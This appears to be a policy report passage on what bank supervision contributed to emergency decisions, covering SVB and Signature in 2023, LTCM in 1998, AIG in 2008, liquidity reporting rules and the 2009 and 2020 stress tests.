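GAO does not rank these sources, and its account depends on what the agencies wrote down and told its staff. Any division of credit among the sources is therefore a matter of judgement, though the documents support a few conclusions.

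Stored figures played the smallest part. The main example is the December Call Reports that Treasury staff consulted. These would have helped staff identify banks that resembled SVB. FDIC staff thought banks with many uninsured deposits and large unrealized losses were especially likely to lose investors' confidence. But Call Reports are public, so anyone could have identified the same banks, and the December reports could not show who was withdrawing money on March 10.

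Regulators got most of their live information through channels that supervision had opened. During the weekend, FDIC examiners were in frequent contact with the banks they considered most at risk and passed what they learned to their managers, who discussed it with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. Federal Reserve staff learned which types of customers were leaving particular banks. The FDIC also learned that several of the uninsured depositors making large withdrawals from other banks were companies, which linked the runs to the risk of missed payrolls.

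The Treasury offers a rough comparison, because it had no examiners to send to the banks. Its staff used public filings and met asset managers, other market participants and representatives of the venture capital industry. Some banks in a similar position to SVB also approached the Treasury. But Treasury staff told GAO they learned from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC that runs were under way at additional banks. Without those agencies, the Secretary would have had ten-week-old figures, market prices, and warnings from people who often stood to gain from a rescue. Venture capital firms, for example, had good information about start-ups, but many of those start-ups had their money in SVB.

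Market prices also mattered. FDIC staff noted that an index of regional bank shares had just had its worst week since 2009. Officials could tell from prices that investors were frightened, but not whether depositors were leaving a particular bank or how much cash it had left. The discount window figures were better evidence of need, but as in 2008, the Federal Reserve would have had them even if it supervised no banks.

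Years of supervision seem to have contributed more through examiners' knowledge of a bank than through stored reports. Examiners who already knew a bank could notice when a figure did not make sense, and they knew whom to ask next. Without that supervision, officials could still have asked a bank for live data. A frightened bank has every reason to answer, and a law could require it to, but its answers might be wrong, as Signature's were.

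This does not mean that officials had assessed the danger beforehand. In GAO's timeline, the first conversations about the systemic consequences of SVB's failure took place on Thursday evening, when the run was well under way. Rules adopted in 2019 had placed SVB in the lowest of four categories of large bank, which faced the lightest extra requirements, so its official classification gave little reason to expect that its failure would threaten other banks.

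### Weaknesses that supervisors knew about

Supervisors had described most of what was wrong with SVB years before it failed. In 2018 examiners noted that its funding was concentrated and could leave at short notice. In 2020 they found that its stress tests gave no insight into a crisis lasting 30 days or less. Yet until June 2022 they gave its liquidity a 1, the best possible score, and the bank an overall CAMELS rating of 2.

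SVB had 31 open supervisory findings at the end of 2022, which the Federal Reserve lists by date. Six findings from November 2, 2021 concerned liquidity. They covered problems such as the bank's plan for raising money in an emergency, how it sorted its deposits by type, and the design of its own liquidity tests. In May 2022 supervisors gave the bank seven more months to address one of the liquidity findings. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022, but SVB failed before they finished it.

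Supervisors were slow partly because SVB changed supervisory programmes as it grew. It passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and moved from a regional programme to one for large banks. The Federal Reserve had no clear plan for the handover, and the new team had to build up its staff and routines after the move. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also attributes part of the problem to a shift in policy that encouraged "a less assertive supervisory approach". Staff who spoke to the Federal Reserve's reviewers described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them. In one case, staff dropped a planned agreement on SVB's information technology because they expected that policymakers would not pursue it.

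The reviewers acknowledged that they wrote with hindsight, and the people who had changed the policy in those years might dispute their reading. But the records support at least the basic criticism. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in the cover letter to its April 2023 review that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023). Supervisors also underestimated some dangers. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* notes that a 2021 internal report on risks across the banking system did not count interest rates or liquidity among the top ones. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later concluded that examiners should have looked closely at what rising rates would do to SVB's bonds, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*.

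Signature's ratings were even less accurate. The FDIC gave the bank an overall 2, meaning satisfactory, from 2017 until Saturday, March 11, 2023, when it cut the score to 5. New York closed the bank the next day. The FDIC had rated Signature's liquidity a 3 since 2019, when it also asked the bank's board to fix its plan for a cash emergency. That request was still outstanding when the bank failed. FDIC staff told GAO that Signature's managers sometimes reported that they had solved a problem when testing showed they had not.

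An internal FDIC review (2023) concluded that examiners should have downgraded Signature's management score to 3 as early as the second half of 2021. The downgrade would probably have lowered the bank's overall rating and led the agency to consider an enforcement action. The review also blamed a shortage of staff. Since 2020, an average of 40 percent of the New York office's positions for examiners of large institutions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

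Supervisors had criticized both banks' plans for raising emergency cash, but neither bank had fixed the problems, and during the runs neither could borrow enough from the Federal Reserve against its assets. If supervisors had forced them to prepare collateral in advance, officials would at least have had more time, though the banks might still have failed. Harris doubted that Signature could have survived a run that fast even with more cash on hand.

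Poor supervision helped create the emergency, but supervisors' contacts helped officials understand it. Most people involved in the weekend had no use for the old ratings. Regulators decided on Sunday to close Signature based on whether it would have enough cash for Monday, even though its overall score on Friday was 2.

### Whether daily reports would have helped

The Federal Reserve received SVB's detailed liquidity report, the FR 2052a, once a month from January 2022. The last month-end figures were for February 28, ten days before the bank closed. SVB would still have filed monthly under the stricter rules that applied before a 2018 law and 2019 rule changes.

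Daily filing would probably have made little difference to decisions about SVB itself. The run began on Thursday, and by that day the San Francisco Reserve Bank was already helping the bank look for collateral. A report on Wednesday's position would have shown the bank after it sold $21 billion of securities but before the run began. Thursday's report would have confirmed what officials had already learned by telephone.

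The monthly reports did contain a slower kind of warning. They allowed the Federal Reserve to calculate SVB's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets a bank can easily sell with the cash it might lose over 30 days of stress. SVB did not have to meet the full standard, and would have fallen short of it in every month from March 2022. By February 2023 its ratio was 82.6 percent, a gap of about $14 billion. These figures imply that the standard assumed a loss of roughly $80 billion in 30 days. SVB's customers asked for, or were expected to ask for, $140 billion in two days. Forcing the bank to close the gap would have made it safer, but would not have protected it from this run.

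Daily reports from other regional banks might have been more valuable. With them, officials could have compared Friday's outflows across dozens of banks on Saturday morning and called the banks with the largest outflows first. A record of ordinary days would also have shown them which withdrawals were unusual. Daily reports would have saved examiners some of the time they spent collecting updated figures, but would not have made the figures accurate. Signature made mistakes in the liquidity reports it was already giving examiners, and its managers had trouble working out how much they needed to borrow. New York has considered exercises that require banks to produce accurate data quickly under stress. These would have addressed Signature's problem more directly than frequent reporting.

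### What happened after the announcement

Signature and SVB opened on Monday, March 13, as banks run by the FDIC, and all their depositors could use their money. By mid-2024 the FDIC estimated the combined loss at $22.4 billion and attributed $19.2 billion of it to protecting uninsured depositors. Other banks had to cover the $19.2 billion.

GAO based its cautiously favourable view of the FDIC's actions on what followed in the markets. Deposits at banks outside the 25 largest fell for two weeks after March 8 and then began to recover. Bank shares steadied after March 13. But the cost of insuring regional banks' debt kept rising until the end of March and stayed mostly above its 2022 levels for the rest of the year, so the announcement did not restore confidence immediately.

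Some indicators moved little by the standards of a crisis. The jump in expected share price swings was smaller than several jumps in 2022, and overall financial conditions stayed looser than their average since 1971. The data fit both the explanation that prompt action limited the damage, which supporters of the exception can offer, and a critic's explanation that the danger was smaller than officials thought.

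The Federal Reserve created a new lending programme, the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities. It valued these securities at face value even if their market price had fallen, so a bank with losses like SVB's could raise cash without selling its bonds at a loss. The Treasury provided $25 billion to protect the Federal Reserve against losses, and the programme's loans reached $79 billion on April 5.

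Both measures were meant to stop the same runs. The exception protected depositors at two banks and led depositors at other banks to expect similar treatment, while the programme helped surviving banks pay depositors who withdrew their money. GAO could not separate the two measures' effects. FDIC and Federal Reserve staff acknowledged that they could not easily trace changes in depositors' behaviour to the FDIC's help.

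Section 905 of the July 2026 housing act (Public Law 119-101) now requires a report to Congress on supervision after a systemic-risk determination. In 2023 such reports were largely up to officials. Barr asked for the review of SVB, the FDIC's chairman commissioned the one on Signature, and Harris ordered New York's. The law already required an inspector general to investigate when a failure caused the insurance fund a material loss, as the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) explains.

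A report on supervision may leave out the crisis weekend. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its SVB review ends the review period on March 8, the day before the run, and excludes the closure and the emergency decisions. If regulators choose the same limits under section 905, Congress will learn which warnings they failed to act on, but it will still depend on GAO to find out whether anything the examiners knew helped the people making the emergency decisions.

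## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and AIG in 2008

When officials judged in September 2008 that Wachovia's failure would be too dangerous, examiners had worked at the bank for years. Officials made the same judgement about the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998 and the insurer American International Group (AIG) in 2008. The Federal Reserve led the response to LTCM and AIG without having supervised either firm, and each judgement took only days. These two cases help show whether officials can decide quickly without supervision, and what their decisions lack when they do.

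### What regulators had on file about LTCM

A hedge fund is a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions that may borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. LTCM began trading in 1994, and its partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board and two Nobel laureates. It looked for gaps between prices that usually moved together. When corporate bonds seemed unusually cheap compared with government bonds, it bought the corporate bonds, bet against the government bonds and waited for the gap to close. It borrowed very large sums to increase its profits.

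At the end of August 1998, LTCM had more than $125 billion of assets and only $2.3 billion of capital, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). A net loss of 2 percent on those assets would have wiped out that capital. LTCM also held derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) with a face value of about $1.4 trillion, although face value is a poor guide to the amount at risk.

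On August 17 Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors everywhere sold risky assets, and the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider in many countries at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month.

Several regulators already had information about the fund, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had received LTCM's accounts for 1997, which showed assets of about 28 times its capital and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. CFTC staff reviewed more than 1,000 such statements a year and found no compliance problems in LTCM's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had quarterly lists of the fund's shareholdings. The Federal Reserve had surveyed large banks about hedge funds in the winter of 1997–98, and their answers raised no particular concern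 about LTCM. Because banks held collateral against what LTCM owed them, bank examiners counted the exposure as small.

None of these agencies thought its information important enough to share with the others. Days before the crisis peaked, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that "hedge funds were strongly regulated by those who lend the money." The government had figures on LTCM's size and debt, but nobody was responsible for working out how its failure would affect markets. Officials faced the same gap with Wachovia ten years later.

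### A Sunday briefing in Greenwich

On September 2, 1998, LTCM wrote to its investors that it had lost 52 percent of its capital that year and wanted more money. The letter soon became widely known. By Friday, September 18, LTCM still had no new investor. McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, testified that he called senior Wall Street figures that day to ask about markets in general, and that they all brought up LTCM. LTCM's partners then invited his staff to a briefing.

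Peter Fisher, the head of the New York Fed's Markets Group, led a team to LTCM's office in Greenwich, Connecticut, on Sunday, September 20. Gary Gensler, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, went with him. In one meeting they learned the broad outline of LTCM's positions, how hard they were to sell, how its funding was deteriorating, and which firms stood to lose most. They also learned that the positions were much larger than other traders imagined and were already moving prices around the world.

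GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) describes the New York Fed's visit to the fund as an oral presentation. Fed officials had no legal authority over the fund, so they did not examine its books or independently analyse what the partners told them. Only the CFTC had jurisdiction, and the Treasury did not notify it until September 23. The CFTC sent auditors that day, as the creditors were agreeing to a rescue.

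Officials mainly feared the effects of everybody trying to leave the same trades at once. LTCM had more than 75 counterparties, the firms on the other side of its loans and contracts. If it defaulted, they would all rush to sell its collateral and replace their LTCM contracts, and prices would move sharply against them. Investors who had never dealt with LTCM would lose money too, and some would then sell as well. McDonough thought that some credit markets might stop working for a day or more and that American businesses would pay more to borrow.

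He did not expect the direct losses to bring down any large firm. LTCM estimated that its 17 biggest counterparties would lose $3 billion to $5 billion in total. The most exposed might have lost $300 million to $500 million each. The eight American firms that joined the rescue each had at least $4.7 billion of equity capital.

McDonough was unusually open about how much his judgement depended on timing, saying he might have judged the risk differently if markets had not just suffered the shock of August. Examiners at LTCM could have told him more about the fund, but he knew the state of markets from his ordinary work at the central bank.

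### The private rescue

Another bad day in the markets could have made LTCM default as early as Wednesday. Early on Tuesday, Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms he thought knew most about LTCM. UBS, a Swiss bank, soon joined them. Two groups of their staff went to Greenwich to see whether the firms could take over LTCM's bonds and shares, while another worked on a joint investment by all the main creditors. By Tuesday afternoon, the groups in Greenwich had decided that taking over the positions would not work.

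On Wednesday morning a separate group of investors offered to buy the portfolio, and McDonough suspended the creditors' talks while LTCM considered the offer. It lapsed at 12:30 p.m. After another five hours of negotiation, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund, leaving the original owners with 10 percent. Two other firms refused to take part. The value of the partners' stake fell from about $1.6 billion at the start of the year to $30 million in November.

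The government made no formal finding. New York Fed officials relied on the Federal Reserve's general statutory goals, such as stable prices and high employment, and lent no money. They provided the room, explained the danger and, by McDonough's account, stayed out of the negotiations over terms. A mistake in their Sunday judgement would therefore have cost the public relatively little. The firms risking their own money had sent staff to Greenwich to study the positions, and they could still walk away.

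The New York Fed also had useful relationships with the creditors. It supervised Bankers Trust, Chase and J.P. Morgan, three of the 14 firms. Some observers worried that this could put undue pressure on these banks to take part. McDonough insisted that no Federal Reserve official had pressured anyone, though a bank may notice what its supervisor wants without an explicit threat. The LTCM case shows that officials can judge a firm they do not supervise, but not how they would have managed if they had supervised none of the creditors.

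### What the Federal Reserve knew about AIG

AIG did have supervisors. State insurance departments oversaw its American insurance companies. AIG also owned a savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency for such banks, oversaw the parent company. The Federal Reserve did not supervise AIG.

The trouble centred on a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. These work rather like insurance on a bond, because the seller pays if the bond defaults. Many of AIG's swaps covered securities made up of risky mortgages. As mortgages went bad in the summer of 2008, customers demanded tens of billions of dollars in cash as collateral. These demands weakened AIG's credit rating, which led to further demands. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to monitor its bailout money, blamed AIG's poor risk management and a lack of regulatory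 oversight in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010).

On Friday, September 12, AIG's representatives told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that it might run out of cash, so officials knew the basic problem four days before they acted. But Lehman Brothers was failing the same weekend, and the panel found that officials concentrated on Lehman and left AIG to look for money on its own. AIG found none, and on Monday Timothy Geithner, McDonough's successor at the New York Fed, said the government would try to organise a private rescue with JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. He gave that up on Tuesday, September 16, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

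AIG's parent was not an insured bank, so the systemic risk exception could not apply. The Federal Reserve Board instead used its own power to make emergency loans to other companies. It had to judge for itself that a disorderly failure would endanger the financial system, but it did not need a determination by the Treasury Secretary.

By Tuesday the quickest sources of information about AIG's cash needs were AIG itself and the banks that had been trying to raise the money. New York's insurance regulator knew the insurance subsidiaries in its state but had not supervised Financial Products. The panel thought JPMorgan and Goldman had severe conflicts of interest, since they would be among the largest beneficiaries of a public rescue. Lawyers who had represented the banks in the private talks switched to representing the Federal Reserve within minutes. They presumably brought useful knowledge,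 but they had gained it while working for AIG's possible lenders.

### The first loan and the later bill

Three weeks later, on October 8, the New York Fed agreed to provide up to $37.8 billion more because firms that had borrowed securities from AIG were returning them and wanted their cash back. The original loan had been expensive, at 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and AIG had two years to repay it. The government also took a 79.9 percent stake. In November officials cut the interest rate, gave AIG five years to repay and had the Treasury invest $40 billion in it. They revised the assistance again in March 2009.

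The government eventually committed about $182.3 billion to AIG, and the amount paid out peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*.

| | LTCM | AIG |
|---|---|---|
| Time from briefing to rescue | Three days | Four days |
| Main source of figures | LTCM's partners, then its creditors' staff | AIG and the banks trying to arrange a loan |
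| First rescue money | $3.6 billion from 14 private firms | Up to $85 billion from the Federal Reserve |
| Later needs | The firms had their money back by December 1999 | Total commitments more than doubled |
| Who bore the risk of a mistake | The private investors | The public |

Officials had to change both the form and the price of AIG's help within two months, which suggests that they did not understand the firm's condition well on September 16. A loan helps a firm that is short of cash, but it does not replace lost capital, and the interest adds to what the firm owes. The growth of AIG's bill does not prove that the first figure was careless, however. Officials may have meant the $85 billion to buy time, and markets became much worse after Lehman failed, which no examiner could have recorded in advance.

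Supervisors who knew AIG Financial Products might have told officials more, but AIG's existing supervision evidently had not made the size of the problem clear in time. Moore, writing for Federal News Network, reported that GAO drew three lessons from the case: look for private solutions sooner, study collateral disputes to identify firms in trouble, and use stress tests to anticipate the effects of government action or inaction. The collateral disputes might have been especially useful in AIG's case. A customer who demanded more cash than AIG thought it owed was giving an independent opinion of what AIG's contracts were worth, and the customers included banks that officials already supervised.

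### Whether the decisions lacked serious analysis

McKinley (2014), who had worked at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, argues in *Run, Run, Run* that serious analysis of the risks was "sorely lacking" once the authorities panicked in late September 2008. He asks whether officials had any numbers to support their fears, and whether money was really leaving the financial system or only moving from weak institutions to strong ones. The AIG loan came slightly before the period he criticises most sharply, but the same questions apply to it.

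He also relies on a rule, defended by the economist Anna Schwartz, that central banks should lend to sound institutions that are short of cash but never to insolvent ones. Schwartz thought officials could easily tell the two apart because supervisors promptly learn which banks have the two worst ratings. Neither LTCM nor AIG's parent had such a rating. Ratings don't always settle the matter for banks either, as Signature's failure showed.

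The officials argued that waiting for better evidence would have been more dangerous. Greenspan told Congress that if LTCM's failure had made markets seize up, it could have damaged firms with no connection to the fund and the economies of many countries (CNNfn, *Fed chief defends bailout*, 1998). The Federal Reserve (2010) defended the AIG loan as protection against "potentially calamitous effects on the U.S. economy" and invited GAO to review its decisions in full. As with Wachovia, these claims are hard to check because the rescues went ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) noted that economists disagreed about whether systemic risk existed.

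The Federal Reserve and the Treasury told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and rescuing everyone it owed. The panel answered that they had other options, such as starting work on a private rescue earlier, combining public and private money, or lending only if AIG's counterparties accepted less than full payment. It admitted that a private rescue would have been difficult and perhaps impossible, and that the options had narrowed sharply by the final hours. Geithner replied that a central banker should not press firms into deals they did not want, and that anything less than full payment would have spread the panic.

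The panel's criticism seems stronger to me than McKinley's, because one can accept that AIG's failure was dangerous and still ask why officials examined so few ways of preventing it. Part of the answer has little to do with supervision, since officials knew on Friday that AIG was in trouble and chose to work on Lehman first. But a regulator with up-to-date information about AIG could have started working on its problems weeks earlier, when asking creditors to share the losses was more realistic.

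### What officials can do without supervision

Officials did not need to have supervised either firm to make a fast judgement. They needed a firm willing to explain itself, people who understood the markets, and either private investors or a legal power to lend. Supervision of the creditors may have helped, but the Federal Reserve got much of what it needed to judge the wider danger from its ordinary contacts with markets.

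The lack of supervision hurt more when officials had to decide how much help to give, in what form and at whose expense. Private investors made those decisions for Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, using their own money. The Federal Reserve made them for AIG in 2008, and it had to rely on figures from people with a stake in the outcome. Knowing a firm beforehand makes such decisions easier to get right and to defend, if the supervisor understands the dangerous part of the business and informs the decision-makers in time.

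Both firms also went to the authorities themselves. They were running out of money and hoped officials could help, so they had good reason to disclose their problems, even if they described them favourably. A company that expected to lose from government action, such as an AI developer that feared an order to withdraw a model, would have less reason to come forward. Officials with no right to demand information might then not learn enough to make a decision.

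## Regulatory reports and stress tests

Banks must report figures on their condition to officials on a fixed schedule, and the largest banks report far more than the rest. How much those figures help in an emergency depends on what they cover and how old they are.

### What banks file, and how old it is

The Call Report covers a bank's assets, debts, income and capital. Banks break down their loans by type, report how many borrowers have fallen behind, and value their bonds at both cost and market prices. Larger banks also estimate their uninsured deposits. Most banks have 30 days after the end of a quarter to file, so the newest figures are a month old when they arrive and nearly four months old just before the next filing. The figures that Treasury staff used in March 2023 were ten weeks old, which is about the average age.

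Figures that old suit problems that grow slowly, such as bad loans or falling bond prices, but they are nearly useless for following a run. The Federal Reserve created the FR 2052a after the 2008 crisis because it had lacked timely information about cash. Companies list the money they expect to receive and pay out, sorted by date and by subsidiary. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report* describes four categories for inflows, four for outflows and two for supplementary facts. The Federal Reserve added more tables in 2022.

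Several items relate to gaps that officials found in earlier crises. Companies report how much more their banks may lend to affiliates under the limit that Wachovia asked the Federal Reserve to relax in September 2008. They also report collateral they would have to hand over if their own condition worsened, and collateral in dispute with their trading partners. After the AIG rescue, GAO wanted officials to watch such disputes. AIG would not have filed the form, but a bank in a collateral dispute with AIG would now have to report the disputed amount.

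Banking companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and foreign banks with at least that much in the United States, must file the Federal Reserve's *FR 2052a Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report*. The largest and most complex companies file every business day, as do somewhat smaller ones that depend heavily on short-term borrowing from markets. The others file monthly.

| Report | Who files | Age of the figures on arrival | Age just before the next filing |
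|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report, quarterly | Every insured bank | About 30 days | Nearly four months |
| FR 2052a, monthly | 23 companies | 10 or 15 days | About six weeks |
| FR 2052a, daily | 18 companies | Up to two business days | Up to three business days |

Even the daily version is slow compared with the events of March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *FR 2052a Instructions* (2014), an early draft, set a noon deadline for figures at most two business days old. On that timetable, a company would report Thursday's withdrawals by Monday and Friday's by Tuesday. Officials decided about SVB and Signature on Sunday, before either report would have been due, so daily filing would have helped them compare banks only if they could also demand the figures early. Monthly filing is slower. A company with ten days to file would have had until March 10, the day California closed SVB, to report its figures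 for February 28.

The Federal Reserve (2021) refused a commenter's request to count the deadline for monthly reports in business days, which would have given filers more time, because timely data were critical to monitoring liquidity. It may also require monthly filers to report more often in a period of stress. But a company that has built its systems for one filing a month may struggle to produce one overnight, as Signature struggled to produce much simpler figures.

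Daily reporting also takes a lot of work. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) puts the average at 221 hours for each daily filing, or about 28 people working a full day. The agency renewed the form for three years without changes in February 2025, after a public consultation that drew no comments.

### Records kept ready for a failure

The FDIC's Part 370 rule, adopted in 2016, is an example of on-demand readiness. It requires banks with two million or more deposit accounts to have computer systems that can work out, within 24 hours of a failure, how much of each customer's money is insured.

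The calculation is harder than it looks because the $250,000 limit applies to each depositor in each ownership category. Suppose a woman has $200,000 in her own name and shares a $300,000 account with her husband. All of the money is insured, because her half of the joint account falls under a separate limit. If she instead had a total of $300,000 in two accounts in her own name, $50,000 would be uninsured. To tell these cases apart, a bank has to link accounts by owner, and trusts and business accounts make this harder.

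The threshold is based on the number of accounts, regardless of how much money they hold. That makes sense if the aim is to pay millions of households quickly, but it works less well for finding dangerous concentrations of uninsured money, because a bank with a few thousand large business customers can fall outside the rule.

Part 371, the FDIC's 2008 rule on records of derivatives and similar contracts, applies only to banks in troubled condition. A bank is in that group if it has a CAMELS rating of 4 or 5, or a rating of 3 and at least $10 billion in assets. Officials can also include a bank that is having serious trouble raising funds. Banks with $50 billion or more in assets keep fuller records than smaller ones. A bank usually has 270 days to comply after it enters the group, or 60 days if its condition is especially bad.

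Under this design, the duty usually begins with a supervisor's judgement, which can come too late. The FDIC downgraded Signature only the day before it closed, so a rule giving the bank 60 days from then to organise its records would not have helped. Requiring every large bank to keep the records all the time would fix that, but healthy banks would pay to maintain records that nobody uses.

### The 2009 stress test

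By early 2009 investors doubted whether the largest American banks could survive a longer recession. On February 25 the bank regulators began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, which tested the big companies against the same hypothetical downturn. The test covered the 19 American companies with more than $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's 2009 paper on its design, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the country's banking system.

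Officials wrote two scenarios. The baseline followed what private forecasters expected in February. The harsher one assumed 10.3 percent average unemployment in 2010 and a 22 percent fall in house prices in 2009, followed by another 7 percent. Each company submitted estimates of its losses and revenues in early March. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then checked them, compared the companies with one another and made their own estimates.

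Regulatory reports supplied the starting balance sheets, but they were too general to show which mortgages would default if house prices kept falling. Supervisors had worked inside these companies for years, yet they had to ask for much of the information. At their request, the companies supplied data on their mortgages in a uniform format, including borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loan compared with the value of the house, location and year. Supervisors also requested data on commercial property loans and credit cards. The teams examined more than 100,000 individual securities. Examiners' knowledge helped the teams judge whether a company's assumptions were believable.

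Officials told the companies their initial results in late April and published the final ones on May 7, ten weeks after the tests began. The economy had worsened in the meantime, and the forecasters' average for unemployment in 2010 had risen from 8.8 percent in February to 9.3 percent by late April. The harsher scenario still assumed higher unemployment than that, but by a smaller margin than its designers had planned.

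GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) found that collecting and combining data had been among the hardest and slowest tasks for the companies. Most said the requests were clear. Some complained that the Federal Reserve expected them to document every assumption but did not fully explain its own method for estimating losses.

The test also had a different purpose from a weekend decision. Officials already believed the banking system was in danger and wanted to know how much capital each company needed. For AIG, officials had to answer a similar question in four days, and revised their answer within weeks.

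### From loss rates to a shortfall

The calculation started with loss rates. For the harsher scenario, officials suggested that companies would lose 7 to 8.5 percent of their main mortgages over two years, 9 to 12 percent of commercial property loans and 18 to 20 percent of credit card balances. They adjusted these for each company's own loans. Then they followed the same steps for everyone:

1. Add up the losses on loans, securities and trading.
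2. Subtract the revenue the company would earn over the two years, after setting aside enough reserves for expected losses in 2011.
3. Reduce the remaining loss by 35 percent, because losses lower a company's taxes.
4. Take the result, and any dividends on preferred shares, out of the company's capital at the end of 2008.
5. Compare what is left with two targets. Common capital, which comes from ordinary shareholders and takes losses first, had to equal at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 capital, which also includes some preferred shares, had to equal at least 6 percent.

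Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets counted according to how risky they are, so a government bond counts for much less than a business loan.

Fifth Third, an Ohio bank, is one of the simpler cases because it had no large trading business. The Federal Reserve published the bank's figures, with those of the other 18 companies, in a second paper with the same main title, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The test assumed that Fifth Third would lose 13.9 percent of its commercial property loans, or $2.9 billion, and 11 percent of its business loans, or $2.8 billion. Together these made up most of its projected losses.

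| Fifth Third in the harsher scenario | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total losses over two years | 9.1 |
| Revenue available to absorb them | 5.5 |
| Loss before tax | 3.6 |
| Loss after 35 percent tax relief | 2.3 |
| Common capital at the end of 2008 | 4.9 |
| Common capital left | 2.6 |
| Target: 4 percent of $112.6 billion | 4.5 |
| Shortfall by this calculation | 1.9 |

The Federal Reserve's published shortfall was $2.6 billion, and its match with the capital left is a coincidence. The simple calculation gives too low a shortfall because it leaves out preferred dividends, assets that new accounting rules were about to bring onto the balance sheet, and limits on counting future tax savings as capital. The tax treatment alone can matter a great deal, since the same calculation with no tax relief gives a shortfall of $3.2 billion.

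Fifth Third easily passed the other test. After the $2.3 billion loss, it would still have had about $9.6 billion of Tier 1 capital, or 8.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. But too little of that capital came from ordinary shareholders. Stronger results in early 2009 and steps it had already taken reduced its published capital need from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

The example also shows how much a bank's calculated shortfall depends on estimates that nobody can check in advance. If Fifth Third's revenue had been $1 billion lower than the teams assumed, or its losses $1 billion higher, its shortfall would have grown by about $650 million.

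### What the test found

In the harsher scenario, the 19 companies would lose $599 billion over two years, and revenue would absorb $363 billion of that. The loss rate on loans, 9.1 percent, was higher than in the worst two years of the 1930s. Ten companies were short of capital by a total of $185 billion, but first-quarter earnings and steps the companies had already taken cut that by $110 billion by May. Citigroup accounted for most of the reduction. Its need fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, mainly because it was exchanging preferred shares for common ones. Bank of America had the largest remaining need, at $33.9 billion.

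Nine of the ten companies raised the money from private investors by the November deadline. The lender GMAC could not, and received $3.8 billion from the Treasury. Under a separate programme, the Treasury had offered capital to any of the 19 that failed to find investors, but it closed that programme without spending anything.

Supervisors normally keep such findings secret. They published these because they thought clear figures would calm investors. Officials from banks, credit rating agencies and the regulators told GAO that publication had worked. Some observers warned GAO against drawing a general lesson, because publishing a weak bank's results without a promise of public money could start a run.

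GAO later compared the test's loss rates with what happened in 2009. The test covered two years, so GAO divided each rate by two.

| Type of loan | Half of the suggested two-year loss rate | Actual loss rate at the 19 companies, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Main mortgages | 3.5 to 4.25 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Business loans | 2.5 to 4 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Commercial property | 4.5 to 6 percent | 2.3 percent |
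| Credit cards | 9 to 10 percent | 10.1 percent |

Actual losses were mostly lower than the test had assumed, as one should expect when a test uses a worse recession than forecasters predicted. The comparison is also rough because losses are rarely spread evenly over two years. GMAC is more worrying because in several categories it lost more in 2009 alone than the test had assumed for both years, even though officials had studied its loans in detail only months earlier.

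Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argue that the 2009 stress test showed how to combine a view of each bank with a view of the whole system. Wachovia's examination reports had lacked that wider view. The argument seems right for capital, since the test applied the same recession to all 19 companies in one calculation. But the test did not model how one company's failure would spread to the others.

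### Detailed loan data, filed regularly

The Federal Reserve later turned its special requests into a regular report, the FR Y-14, which banking companies with at least $100 billion in assets file. Each month they report on individual mortgages and credit card accounts, and each quarter they report business loans of $1 million or more, commercial property loans, securities and trading positions. The Federal Reserve now regularly receives, in a standard format, the information that companies had to assemble on request in 2009.

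The Federal Reserve wrote the scenarios for its 2020 stress test before the pandemic shut down the economy, and by spring they were out of date. It kept the regular test but added an analysis of three possible paths for the economy: a quick recovery, a slow one, and a recovery followed by a second slump. Unemployment in these scenarios peaked at between 15.6 and 19.5 percent. The analysis projected loan losses of $560 billion to $700 billion across 34 companies, and a fall in their average ratio of common capital to risk-weighted assets from 12 percent at the end of 2019 to between 7.7 and 9.5 percent.

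The Federal Reserve published these results on June 25, 2020, about 15 weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It then suspended banks' share buybacks for the next quarter and capped their dividends. The whole 2009 exercise took less time, even though the Federal Reserve had regular data in 2020. Those data let it change the scenario without first spending weeks collecting basic loan data.

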